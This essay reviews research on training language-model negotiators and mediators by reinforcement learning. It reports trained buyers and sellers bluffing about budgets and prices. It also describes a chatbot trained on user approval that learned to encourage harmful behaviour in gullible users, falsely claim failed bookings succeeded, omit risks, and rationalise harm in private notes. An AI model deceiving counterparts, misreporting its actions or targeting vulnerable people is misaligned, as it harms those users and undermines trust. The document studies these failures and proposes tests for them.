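Liu and colleagues gave a language model this freedom when they trained it to buy products and rewarded it with a share of the surplus. Unlike Lewis and colleagues, they did not first train the model to imitate negotiators. They updated it 60 times, each time using 512 negotiations of up to six rounds.

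The untrained model tended to open close to its budget. During the first 12 updates it learned to open much lower, and its share of the surplus grew. Between updates 12 and 20, its offers were so low that sellers kept walking away, and the reward stopped rising because the zeros from failed talks cancelled out the gains from occasional bargains. Over the next ten updates it raised its opening offers slightly, and more talks ended in deals again. In the second half of training its opening offers fell again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

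Liu and colleagues tested the trained model on 128 products that were not used in its training. For comparison, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play the buyer without special training.

| Buyer | Average reward | Deals | Buyer's share of the surplus when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.01 | 73% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 92% | 44% |
| Model after training | 0.77 | 92% | 84% |

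The advantage carried over to a stronger opponent. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained model earned 0.41 as the buyer, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.4 in the same role. The trained model reached fewer deals, 75% against 91%, but its better terms more than made up for the deals it lost. This had not been true of the strongest 2017 agent when it negotiated with people.

Liu and colleagues attribute the late improvement to persuasion, saying the model had learned to keep sellers talking while it made very low offers. It may instead have gotten better at choosing when to concede and by how much. One could test this by replaying the same offers with plain messages and checking whether sellers still accepted. The paper includes no such test, so the evidence for persuasion comes mainly from reading transcripts.

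One pair of transcripts involves a cologne listed at $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. Before training, the model opened at $50, then offered $56 and told the seller this was its maximum. The seller accepted. After training, the model opened at $10, pleading a tight budget. It raised its offer to $25 and then to $30, claimed it could go no higher, and the seller gave in. The seller's profit fell from $32.76 to $6.76.

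The claim about $30 was false, because the model had noted in its private reasoning for the same turn that even $35 was within its budget. At least in this example, training had replaced a true statement about the budget with a bluff. But the plea about a tight budget came almost word for word from the instructions, whose sample message also asks for a price of $10. The seller, a copy of the untrained model, also bluffed when it said it couldn't go below $30.

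Liu and colleagues did not measure deception, though it would have been fairly easy. They had a record of every budget, every cost and all the private reasoning, so they could have compared what the buyer said about its limit with its actual limit, both before and after training.

Their data also can't show whether the trained buyer would push a seller into a loss, because the software blocked any sale below cost. But sellers' profits did shrink, from 76% of the surplus in deals with the untrained model to 16% in deals with the trained one.

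The trained buyer also conceded little to sellers who pleaded. When the researchers instructed sellers to act desperate and beg for a higher price, it earned 0.70, slightly less than the 0.77 it earned from ordinary sellers, so there is no sign that it took extra advantage of desperation. GPT-5.4 earned 0.38 from the desperate sellers. The trained buyer earned only 0.12 from sellers instructed to refuse almost everything.

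### Learning to walk away

Liu and colleagues report separately on the negotiations in which the seller's cost was higher than the buyer's budget, so no deal could benefit both sides. The buyer's average reward in these started at −0.44, because the untrained model kept making offers it couldn't afford, and rose towards zero as the model learned to quit. Over the same period, its reward in negotiations where a good deal was possible rose from 0.02 to 0.83. A gated reward can therefore teach a model to refuse, provided that a bad deal scores worse than no deal.

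Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, used a reward without that feature. They trained two smaller models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to play both buyer and seller. They first had the models imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, bargaining with itself, then trained them by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

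The reward had four parts. A model could earn up to 0.5 for writing its moves in the right format, 0.5 for moves that the software could execute, 0.5 for consistency between its offers, and 1 for its share of the surplus. The last part was zero if there was no deal or if the model accepted a deal at a loss.

Imitation led the models to take a much larger share of the surplus but, in most cases, to make fewer deals. After reinforcement learning, they were roughly back where they had started. The table shows their results against GPT-4.1 when a beneficial deal was possible. Each cell multiplies the share of negotiations that ended in a deal by the model's average share of the surplus in those deals. The product is roughly what the surplus part of the reward would average per negotiation.

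| Model and role | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, buyer | 70.0% × 22.4% = 0.16 | 86.3% × 40.8% = 0.35 | 69.8% × 20.4% = 0.14 |
| 8 billion, seller | 80.0% × 32.5% = 0.26 | 70.3% × 60.6% = 0.43 | 78.3% × 31.7% = 0.25 |
| 14 billion, buyer | 97.3% × 23.3% = 0.23 | 71.8% × 44.8% = 0.32 | 95.5% × 22.0% = 0.21 |
| 14 billion, seller | 97.3% × 39.4% = 0.38 | 49.3% × 58.0% = 0.29 | 99.0% × 40.2% = 0.40 |

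Bergemann and colleagues argue that the reward pushed the models towards closing deals. Walking away always scored zero on the surplus part of the reward, while a deal could score more and never scored less. This fits the larger model's results as a seller, where it went from closing half its negotiations to nearly all of them and earned more by doing so.

This explanation fits the other three rows less well. In all of them, reinforcement learning lowered the average surplus, even though part of the reward was for surplus. The smaller model even closed fewer deals as a buyer than before. Something else must have contributed, possibly the consistency score. One of its two rules was never to accept an offer worse than one already refused, and breaking either rule lowered the reward by 0.25, as much as losing a quarter of the surplus would. A model that settles early has fewer chances to break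 the rules. This is speculation, since the researchers did not vary the parts of the reward.

The evidence on loss-making deals supports their argument better. When no beneficial deal was possible, the smaller model as a seller still made a deal with GPT-4.1 in 4% of negotiations before training, 0.5% after imitation, and 4% again after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, an OpenAI model absent from its training, the rate went from 4% to 0.25% and then to 6.5%. The larger model stayed at or below 0.25% throughout. A reward that doesn't distinguish a refusal from a loss doesn't discourage a model from accepting losses, though it won't necessarily cause the model to accept them.

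Bergemann and colleagues counted the loss-making deals that the other side accepted, though they did not measure deception either. Almost none occurred after training. They were more common when the researchers had five leading models of 2025 bargain with each other without training them. With OpenAI's o3 as the buyer and no beneficial deal possible, sellers sold at a loss in 5% of negotiations. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of its negotiations, and a second copy of o3 never did. The same pressure from o3 could have produced both results, so they don't show that it pressed GPT-4.1 harder than it pressed its own copy.

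## Training against a partner who almost always agrees

The simulated partner that Lewis and colleagues used in 2017 accepted almost any offer. About 80% of the human dialogues it had learned to imitate ended in a deal, so it had seen few refusals. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue that an agent has no reason to learn to compromise with such a partner. They repeated the training with different partners and found that the same selfish reward could produce an agent that conceded more and left people better off.

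One of their dialogues shows how much the imitator would concede. It had to divide two books, a hat and three balls with an agent trained by the 2017 method. The hat was worth 7 points to the imitator, each ball 1, and the books nothing. It offered the agent the balls and one book, which would have given each side 7 points. The agent said it would take the balls and the hat. The imitator wrote "deal" and was left with only the two books, so it scored 0 instead of 7, while the agent scored 8, one point more than under the first offer.

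When two copies of the trained agent negotiated with each other, neither would compromise. In the example Chawla and colleagues print, the copies repeated their demands until the conversation reached its length limit, and both scored zero.

### Two rewards and three partners

The researchers trained six agents, using two rewards and three training partners. The selfish reward was the agent's own points, as in 2017. For the fair reward they borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, because pure selfishness did not explain how people behave:

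*U* = *x* − *a* × max(0, *y* − *x*) − *b* × max(0, *x* − *y*)

Here *x* is the agent's points and *y* its partner's. The coefficient *a* is the penalty for each point the agent is behind, and *b* is the penalty for each point it is ahead. If both are zero, the agent is selfish. Chawla and colleagues set both to 0.75 for the fair agents. For these agents, the 8–0 deal is worth 8 − 0.75 × 8 = 2, while the 7–7 deal that the selfish agent turned down is worth 7.

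When a fair agent is ahead, its reward is 0.25*x* + 0.75*y*, so a point for its partner counts three times as much as a point for itself. When it is behind, its reward is 1.75*x* − 0.75*y*, which falls below zero, the score for no deal, if the agent gets less than three-sevenths of what its partner gets. So a fair agent has reason to refuse very lopsided deals, but not all unequal ones. If its partner gets 8 points and it gets 4, its reward is 1, which is still better than no deal.

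All six agents started as copies of the imitator. The researchers first trained two of them against the imitator, one with each reward, and then used these two as partners for the other four. Each agent had nearly 16,000 practice conversations, and any conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a walk-away, with zero points for both sides. An agent that faced the selfish partner could no longer count on it to give in before the message limit.

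### How the six agents did with people

The researchers then recruited people through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, and collected 90 to 103 conversations for each agent. Nobody took part more than once. The averages in the first two columns of results count a walk-away as zero.

| Reward | Training partner | People's points | Agent's points | Walk-aways | People's points in deals | Agent's points in deals |
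|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitator | 4.70 | 5.58 | 19.8% | 5.86 | 6.96 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 24.4% | 6.07 | 6.88 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 6.18 | 5.90 | 9.7% | 6.85 | 6.54 |
| Fair | Imitator | 5.72 | 5.99 | 5.2% | 6.03 | 6.32 |
| Fair | Fair agent | 5.87 | 6.04 | 6.0% | 6.24 | 6.43 |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.59 | 5.80 | 5.2% | 5.89 | 6.12 |

Training the selfish agent against a selfish partner instead of the imitator halved its walk-aways and raised people's average from 4.70 to 6.18 points. Slightly more than half of that gain came from better terms in the deals people made, and the rest came from the additional deals. The agent earned about 0.4 points less per deal but lost fewer deals. The six agents' own averages did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that bargaining harder raised the agent's own average.

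Selfish agents earned more than fair ones in negotiations that ended in a deal (6.8 points against 6.3), but this advantage disappeared once walk-aways were counted. The choice of partner made little difference for the fair agents.

Chawla and colleagues single out the selfish agent trained with the selfish partner as the best of the six, but its lead over the fair agents is small. People averaged 6.18 points with it and 5.87 with the best fair agent, each with a standard error of about 0.3. There is stronger evidence that the partner matters when the reward is selfish, but each row of the table describes a single trained agent, and another training run might have given a different result. The two sides also entered conflicting versions of the final deal in nearly 30% of cases, and the researchers corrected most of these by hand.

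After each negotiation, people rated how satisfied they were with the outcome and how much they liked their opponent. They rated the fair agents significantly higher on both. Of the three selfish agents, the one trained against the selfish partner got the best ratings, close to those of the fair agents.

The researchers also had the agents negotiate with each other, 388 times per pairing. The selfish agents that had practised on the imitator or on a fair partner tended to exploit fair agents, but they deadlocked and scored very little against partners as stubborn as themselves. The selfish agent that had practised on a selfish partner and its opponents both did well in nearly every pairing.

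A selfish agent can therefore learn to concede when it risks losing a deal, but it learns to take as much as it can when its partner never leaves. Chawla and colleagues compare the first result to Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which people pursuing their own profit benefit others. But the agent had learned only to avoid deadlock, and it still took as much as it could without causing one.

In one conversation, the agent and a person were dividing a book, four hats and two balls. The person offered all the hats, which would have given the agent 8 points and left the person 10. The agent replied "i need the hats and the book", although the book was worth nothing to it. It held out until the person added a ball, which raised the agent's score to 9 and lowered the person's to 7. This is a clearer case of feigned interest than the 2017 example, because the agent said something false about what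 it needed. A single conversation can't show that the agent had learned this as a tactic.

### Newer negotiators and their partners

Liu and colleagues' language-model buyer faced a similar threat because its simulated sellers could quit, and for a while it learned to raise its offers. How much an agent concedes therefore seems to depend on what its partner will tolerate.

One possible solution is to train against many kinds of partner. Chawla and colleagues tried this, but training became unstable when the partner kept changing. Bergemann and colleagues kept GPT-4.1 as the only opponent partly to avoid similar instability, since two models that learn together can settle into useless behaviour.

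In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained seller models of four sizes to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms, such as price, delivery and a service plan. Two OpenAI models played the buyers, which had little reason to leave. They were instructed to treat any deal above their minimum as better than none and, late in the conversation, to converge. The sellers had even less reason to leave, because they scored −0.3 for failing to agree and 0 for the worst possible contract.

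The researchers tested the sellers on two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Terra. At the standard learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the model, training improved the two largest sellers' results, but the buyers lost about nine-tenths of what these sellers gained. At three times that rate, the buyers lost only about half as much as the sellers gained, and the combined value of the deals rose, so a seller trained with compliant buyers could learn to do more than extract value from them.

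The researchers also trained one of the smallest sellers at ten times the standard rate. It improved on average, but mostly against GPT-5.6-Terra, which is from the same family as the training buyers. Its messages also got worse, and 92% contained stray fragments of the code it used to submit offers. Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that a seller trained this hard "exploits the pool" of simulated buyers. They didn't test any of the sellers on people.

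### Are simulated people more agreeable than real ones?

Modern simulated partners are usually general-purpose language models instructed to play a role. They don't inherit the 80% deal rate of the 2017 dialogues, but their developers have trained them to be helpful, which could also make them likely to agree.

In customer service, simulated customers seem easier to deal with than people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers who brought the same 165 requests, such as changing a flight, to the same AI agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers volunteered more information and complained less. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. However, the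 people were also playing assigned roles, and a customer who helps an agent find a booking wouldn't necessarily accept a bad price.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with people deciding whether to spend their own money. It used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a language model the real conversation up to some point, asked it to write the parent's next message, and had another model classify both the real and the simulated message.

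The simulated messages made parents who never paid look much more open to persuasion. These parents showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages and 13.5% of the simulated ones. They weighed up a purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. Where one parent had written "Busy", the simulated parent asked about the price. The difference was much smaller for parents who did eventually pay.

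Sales pressure also appeared to work better on the simulated parents than on real ones. After a sales pitch, 75% of the simulated parents' messages showed them weighing up a purchase, compared with 45% of the real parents' messages. After a neutral question, the two shares were almost the same. When the agent pushed to close the sale, 10.7% of simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 18.9% of real ones. An agent that practised on these simulated parents could learn to overestimate how well pitching and pushing work, though this is an inference, since Chen did not train an agent. Despite its title, the paper examined only the next message, not whether a simulated customer would eventually leave.

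Chen tried to correct this by telling the simulated customer that it may lose interest. On average, the simulated parents became about as resistant as the real ones. But the added resistance was spread over everyone, so the simulated versions of parents who went on to pay were now too reluctant. The gap in accuracy between payers and non-payers barely changed, and the model did not become much better at predicting which parents were uninterested.

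Results vary more across studies of bargaining and disputes. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) used models to simulate a buyer and seller arguing over a sports jersey bought online, with a refund, apologies and hostile reviews in dispute. They matched the models' personalities and priorities to those of people who had role-played the same dispute. The table shows how often one side walked away.

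| Who played both sides | Walk-aways |
|---|---|
| People | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% |

Only Claude was more inclined to settle than people were. All four models also expressed more anger than people did, so a simulated disputant can sound furious without ever leaving the negotiation. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that models also varied in price bargaining. On a scale of how rigidly bargainers held to their positions, people scored between 0.64 and 0.72, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently, but even among these, not every model was too agreeable.

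Researchers are also trying to build more realistic partners. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes UserLM, a model trained on the users' side of real conversations, which writes more realistic messages than a model told to play a role. But when Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM, it scored 62.0 out of 100 for overall resemblance to real users, while the best general-purpose model scored 76.0. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports that refining the descriptions of the characters a model plays raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 56.2 to 70.8 on a 100-point measure of how closely its behaviour matched people's. People compared with one another scored 88.0.

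### What a mediator would learn from agreeable disputants

These results don't carry over directly to a mediator rewarded for agreement. A negotiator can always win more points from a partner who accepts anything, but a mediator whose disputants accept anything already gets the full reward. If nearly every practice conversation ends in a settlement, nearly all of them get the same score, and the training algorithm has few differences in score to learn from. The mediator might then learn almost nothing, good or bad.

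Training against simulated disputants who resist at first, yield when pressed and never leave is more dangerous. In the earlier example with parties A and B, pressing B makes a deal less likely once B's risk of walking out passes 36%. A mediator trained on a simulated B who never walked out would learn to press anyway, because pressing would seem to work in training. If the real B gave in instead of leaving, the mediator would get a settlement, but on worse terms for B.

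Using tougher disputants might not fix this. The selfish negotiator saved deals by giving up some of its own points, but a mediator has no points to give up and can only ask one of the parties to concede. If A tends to leave when pressed and B tends to stay, training will discourage pressure on A and encourage it on B. The threat of losing the deal would then protect the firm party and leave the pliable one with worse terms.

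It would help more if the simulated B knew its outside option and left whenever the terms fell below it. B could still lose part of its surplus under pressure, but a mediator could no longer earn a reward by pushing B into a deal worse than no deal. Chen's results suggest that general instructions to be less cooperative are unlikely to achieve this. A developer could adjust simulated disputants until 13% walked away, as people did in the jersey quarrel, but those who left might not be the ones whose terms were worse than their outside option.

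## Whether a model learns to single out the person who will yield

A mediator has to identify the more pliable party and treat the two parties differently in order to press that one harder. Untrained language models seem better at identifying the pliable party than at treating the two differently. The best evidence that training can teach both skills comes from chatbots that were rewarded for pleasing their users in conversations that weren't negotiations.

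### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies, and put it into four kinds of conversation.

| Environment | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
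|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a temptation, such as drinking or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

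In each round of training, the chatbot held a batch of conversations with another model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that makes thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

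Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit said she was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful when trained this way.

The researchers acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and the simulated users who took harmful advice were pleased with the result.

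### Two users in a hundred

At first, every simulated user rated harmful replies highly. Many real people seeking help from a therapist would not, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users rated encouragement highly and had short profiles suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users rated it poorly and had profiles suggesting that they made their own decisions.

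The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gameable users while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when only 2% of users were gameable. Nobody had told it to treat the groups differently, but doing so was the only way to get high ratings from both.

A profile that describes someone as gullible makes a gameable user easy to single out, so the researchers tried weaker clues in a population where half the users were gameable. In one version, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. The researchers suggest that the description "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

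In another version, both groups began with identical messages and profiles, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their later responses. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. A mediator may also have to test the parties to find out who will yield. The result suggests that training can teach a model to do this, though with many mistakes.

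### Attempts to prevent it

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. Safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the data. They improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, so it looked safer than it was. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on those tests even without the extra safety data.

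The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot was trained on them. The researchers tried filtering with a general instruction, a written list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere.

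In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that got through. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. A filter on a mediator might similarly catch threats and invented facts but miss a habit of reminding only one party how much a trial would cost.

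Reading the model's reasoning might not reveal the targeting either. When Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot write private notes before answering, it almost always used them to justify harmful advice as good for the user. An AI mediator could likewise write that the party more likely to yield would benefit from putting the dispute behind them.

### What carries over to a mediator

A mediator's situation differs in an important way from these experiments with user feedback. In the therapy conversations, the person who received the harmful reply also rated it, and liked it, so the chatbot learned to tell gullible people what they wanted to hear. A mediator that presses someone to concede is telling them something unwelcome. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn whom to target, but not that it would learn to apply pressure. The closest parallel is the booking chatbot,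 which talked people out of something they wanted because that improved its score.

The learning process carries over to negotiation and mediation. Training can teach a model to behave differently with one kind of person than with everyone else. This requires only that the two groups respond differently and that something in the conversation indicates which group a person belongs to.

Singling out one of two disputants may also be easier than finding the 2% of users who are gameable. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much reward from a gameable user as it loses from anyone else. It then raises expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue can establish that only if it is more than 49 times as common among them as among the rest. A mediator choosing between two people starts from roughly even odds, so a slight clue is enough. It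 also loses little by guessing wrong, since pressing the firm party still made a deal slightly more likely in the earlier acceptance model.

A mediator's score, however, is harder to learn from. Williams and colleagues' chatbot got a rating for each reply in conversations of one or two turns. When they used conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and produced no more harm than it had with the short ones. A mediation can last much longer and end with a single score, which doesn't show which message helped.

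### A seller that can choose its buyer

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* comes closer to bargaining under pressure, and its agent can choose which buyer to pressure. The agent is a seller with one item who negotiates privately with three buyers. It can't see their budgets, which are 40–55%, 65–80% and 100–115% of the list price. The seller can send seven messages in total and at most three to any buyer, so it can't bargain fully with everyone. The buyers are copies of the one that Liu and colleagues trained. The software makes them all open at 25–30% of the list price, so the seller can learn almost nothing about their budgets from their first offers.

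The researchers trained the seller for 72 updates, rewarding it for its surplus. During the first 12, it mainly learned to stop selling below cost. Over the next 18, its deal rate rose from about 46% to 62%, but it contacted fewer buyers and settled with whoever was closest to an acceptable price, usually for little more than its own cost. A reward for agreement would encourage much the same behavior, and a seller rewarded a flat amount per deal would have gained little from learning more about budgets than it needed to close.

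This seller kept improving because its reward rose with the price. It began contacting more buyers again, quoting each a high price and watching who raised their offer. By the end of training, about 97% of its deals were with the buyer who had the largest budget. On products it had not seen in training, the figure was 99.5%, up from 57.1% before training.

One negotiation was over a stroller caddy listed at $34.99, which had cost the seller $18.75. Three buyers opened at $9.95, $10.45 and $9.28. The seller told the second buyer that it could not accept less than the list price, and that buyer went up to $18. The seller tried the same price on the other two, who didn't raise their offers enough, and then returned to the second, who offered $32.50. The seller accepted, so its claim about the list price had been false. The second buyer's budget was $38.37, and the other two had budgets of $17.64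 and $25.83.

### Wealth or pliability?

In this experiment, the seller found the buyer with the most money by holding firm and seeing who conceded. A seller looking for a buyer who gives in easily would do the same. The buyers were copies of one model with different budgets, so the buyer who conceded most was usually the richest.

Among people, the buyer with the larger budget could be the less willing to raise an offer. Suppose one buyer has a budget of $40 but never offers more than $25, while another has a budget of $32 and offers $31 as soon as the seller refuses a lower price. The seller's reward is higher if it picks the second buyer, despite the smaller budget. A seller trained on a mixture of such buyers would probably learn to look for rising offers, whatever caused them.

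The researchers ran a harder test with five buyers whose budgets could fall anywhere between 40% and 115% of the list price. They took the buyers from three stages of the same training run, so the buyers' bargaining styles may have differed a little, and let them choose their own opening offers. The trained seller still obtained 77% of the available surplus in the deals it made, but only 70.7% of those deals were with the buyer with the largest budget. Some of the other deals may have gone to buyers who yielded sooner, or to buyers whose budgets were almost as large. A test that gave every buyer the same budget and varied only how quickly they conceded would show whether the seller singles out those who yield, but the paper doesn't report one.

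Models differ in how much they give away. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), fifteen agents took turns asking each other for money. The agent holding the money started with $100 and was told to keep as much as it could. The holder's identity accounted for 22% of the variation in how much changed hands and the asker's for 4%, after the researchers removed the agents most likely to exaggerate that difference. If an agent could choose whom to ask, it might therefore gain more by picking a generous holder than by getting better at asking.

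A mediator can't choose its parties, however. The seller could drop a buyer who wouldn't compromise, but a mediator needs both disputants to agree, so it can only choose which of them to try to persuade.

### Models that notice but don't take advantage

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that models often fail to exploit what they know about the other side, which leaves room for training to improve this skill. They had two copies of Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each side received a score, where 0 means the deal was no better for it than walking away and 1 means it got everything it wanted.

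| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better. The seller's own score fell by an amount small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller. The seller seems to have used the list mainly to learn what would please the buyer. When an informed side moved towards what the other wanted, it usually got nothing in return on its own priorities. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior also got about the same price as those who didn't.

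The models had understood the information. Their written reasoning identified the other side's priorities early, and by the middle of the negotiation more than 70% of the priorities that informed buyers named were correct. Informed buyers were partly repeating a list they had been given, but models without the list also did better than chance, so they must have inferred something from the conversation. The researchers then required both sides, before each offer, to name a concession and something to ask for in return. This did not make the deals more efficient, and among informed pairs the share that failed to agree rose from 13% to 20%.

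These models were inferring their opponents' preferences, which differs from inferring how readily an opponent would yield. Someone may care a great deal about the warranty and still give it up at the first refusal. The study supports the narrower point that a model can have useful information about its opponent and gain little from it.

Smaller models were also poor at using their own bargaining position. *LLM Rationalis?*, which found some of them far too ready to concede, also varied how strong the buyer or seller was in a house sale by changing their alternatives and time pressure. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000. When the prompts included details of the house, o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, typically paid the full $235,000 as a strong buyer but got only $226,300 as a strong seller. GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 whether the buyer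 was strong or weak.

Without those imposed differences in strength, people relied mainly on listening and probing questions in 30% of their negotiations, while each of the models did so in less than 5%. A negotiator that rarely probes will learn little about who might yield. But each of these small models bargained only against a copy of itself.

More capable models can do well without adapting to the other side. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had six models play each other as buyer and seller, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to out-earn its opponents in both roles. When it negotiated with itself, the first offer and the final price had a correlation of about 0.91. Its advantage may therefore have come from good opening offers, which it could have made without working out which opponents would yield easily.

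### Agents that bargain for real people

Two field tests by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, show who loses when agents of unequal ability bargain. In *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about things they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them without further input. The company ran four versions of the market at once and carried out the trades from one. In two versions, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

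People represented by Haiku got worse prices. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median item sold for $12. The same person bought a broken folding bicycle for $65 when Opus represented its owner and for $38 when Haiku did.

The people who lost out mostly didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

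This doesn't show that Opus recognised weaker opponents and pushed them harder. Haiku could have done worse against the same behaviour, and some of its losses began before anyone had pushed it. For example, Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and came down to $35, while Opus asked $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. A more informative test would compare how Opus treated Haiku and another Opus after both had responded in the same way.

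Some participants had told their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no statistically significant effect on prices once the company accounted for higher asking prices. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which agents traded books on behalf of employees, also found that the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. The market fell short mostly because the agents knew so little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, agents correctly picked which of two books their person would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

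### How training could close the gap

Agents in Anthropic's market gained little from instructions to bargain hard, and agents selling cars gained little from a template for trading concessions. But training on results can teach a model to apply pressure when it sees the clues that precede a good score. Williams and colleagues' experiment with favourite colours shows that the model doesn't have to form an explicit belief about the other person and then plan around it.

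In the multi-buyer experiment, GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model set to reason at length, contacted 2.94 of the three buyers on average but made only 38.2% of its deals with the richest. The much smaller trained seller contacted 2.47 on average and nearly always chose the richest. Much like the informed car sellers, GPT-5.1 failed to act on what it could have learned from the buyers. A reward for the final deal trains a model on whole negotiations instead of single replies, as Cosentino and colleagues recommend.

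Training can teach discrimination only if the simulated partners vary, though, and if they reveal the difference before the conversation ends.

For a model to learn to single out the person who will yield, treating everyone alike must also reduce its reward. The therapy chatbot lost ratings when it encouraged users who weren't gameable, and the multi-buyer seller had too few messages to bargain fully with all three buyers. If a mediator can press both parties without limit and lose neither, it can collect its reward without working out which of them is more likely to yield. That would change if the mediation were limited in length or if a firm party would walk out when pressed.

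A developer could test for targeting by running the same dispute twice with a trained mediator, swapping which party yields easily and keeping each party's claims, evidence and outside options the same. If the mediator puts more pressure on whichever party yields easily in both runs, it is responding to that trait rather than to the strength of the party's case. Running the same test on the model before training would show whether the reward had caused the targeting.

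## A mediator trained to get disputes resolved

In 2026 Wei and colleagues built ProMediAgent, which appears to be the only published dispute mediator trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward was based on a judge model's verdict on whether the dispute was resolved. After training, the judge model classified far more disputes as resolved, but by the researchers' own measure, the disputants moved hardly any further towards accepting a settlement than they had before training.

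### Cases, strategies and simulated disputants

Wei and colleagues collected 972 real cases from 15 Chinese books on mediation. About a fifth were quarrels between neighbours, and most of the others concerned jobs, families, or land and estates. They used language models to rewrite each case as a conversation of about 18 messages. They gave the models the agreement that the real parties had reached and told them that mediation typically ends with one. A model trained on these conversations will see few, if any, cases in which stopping without a deal was the right result.

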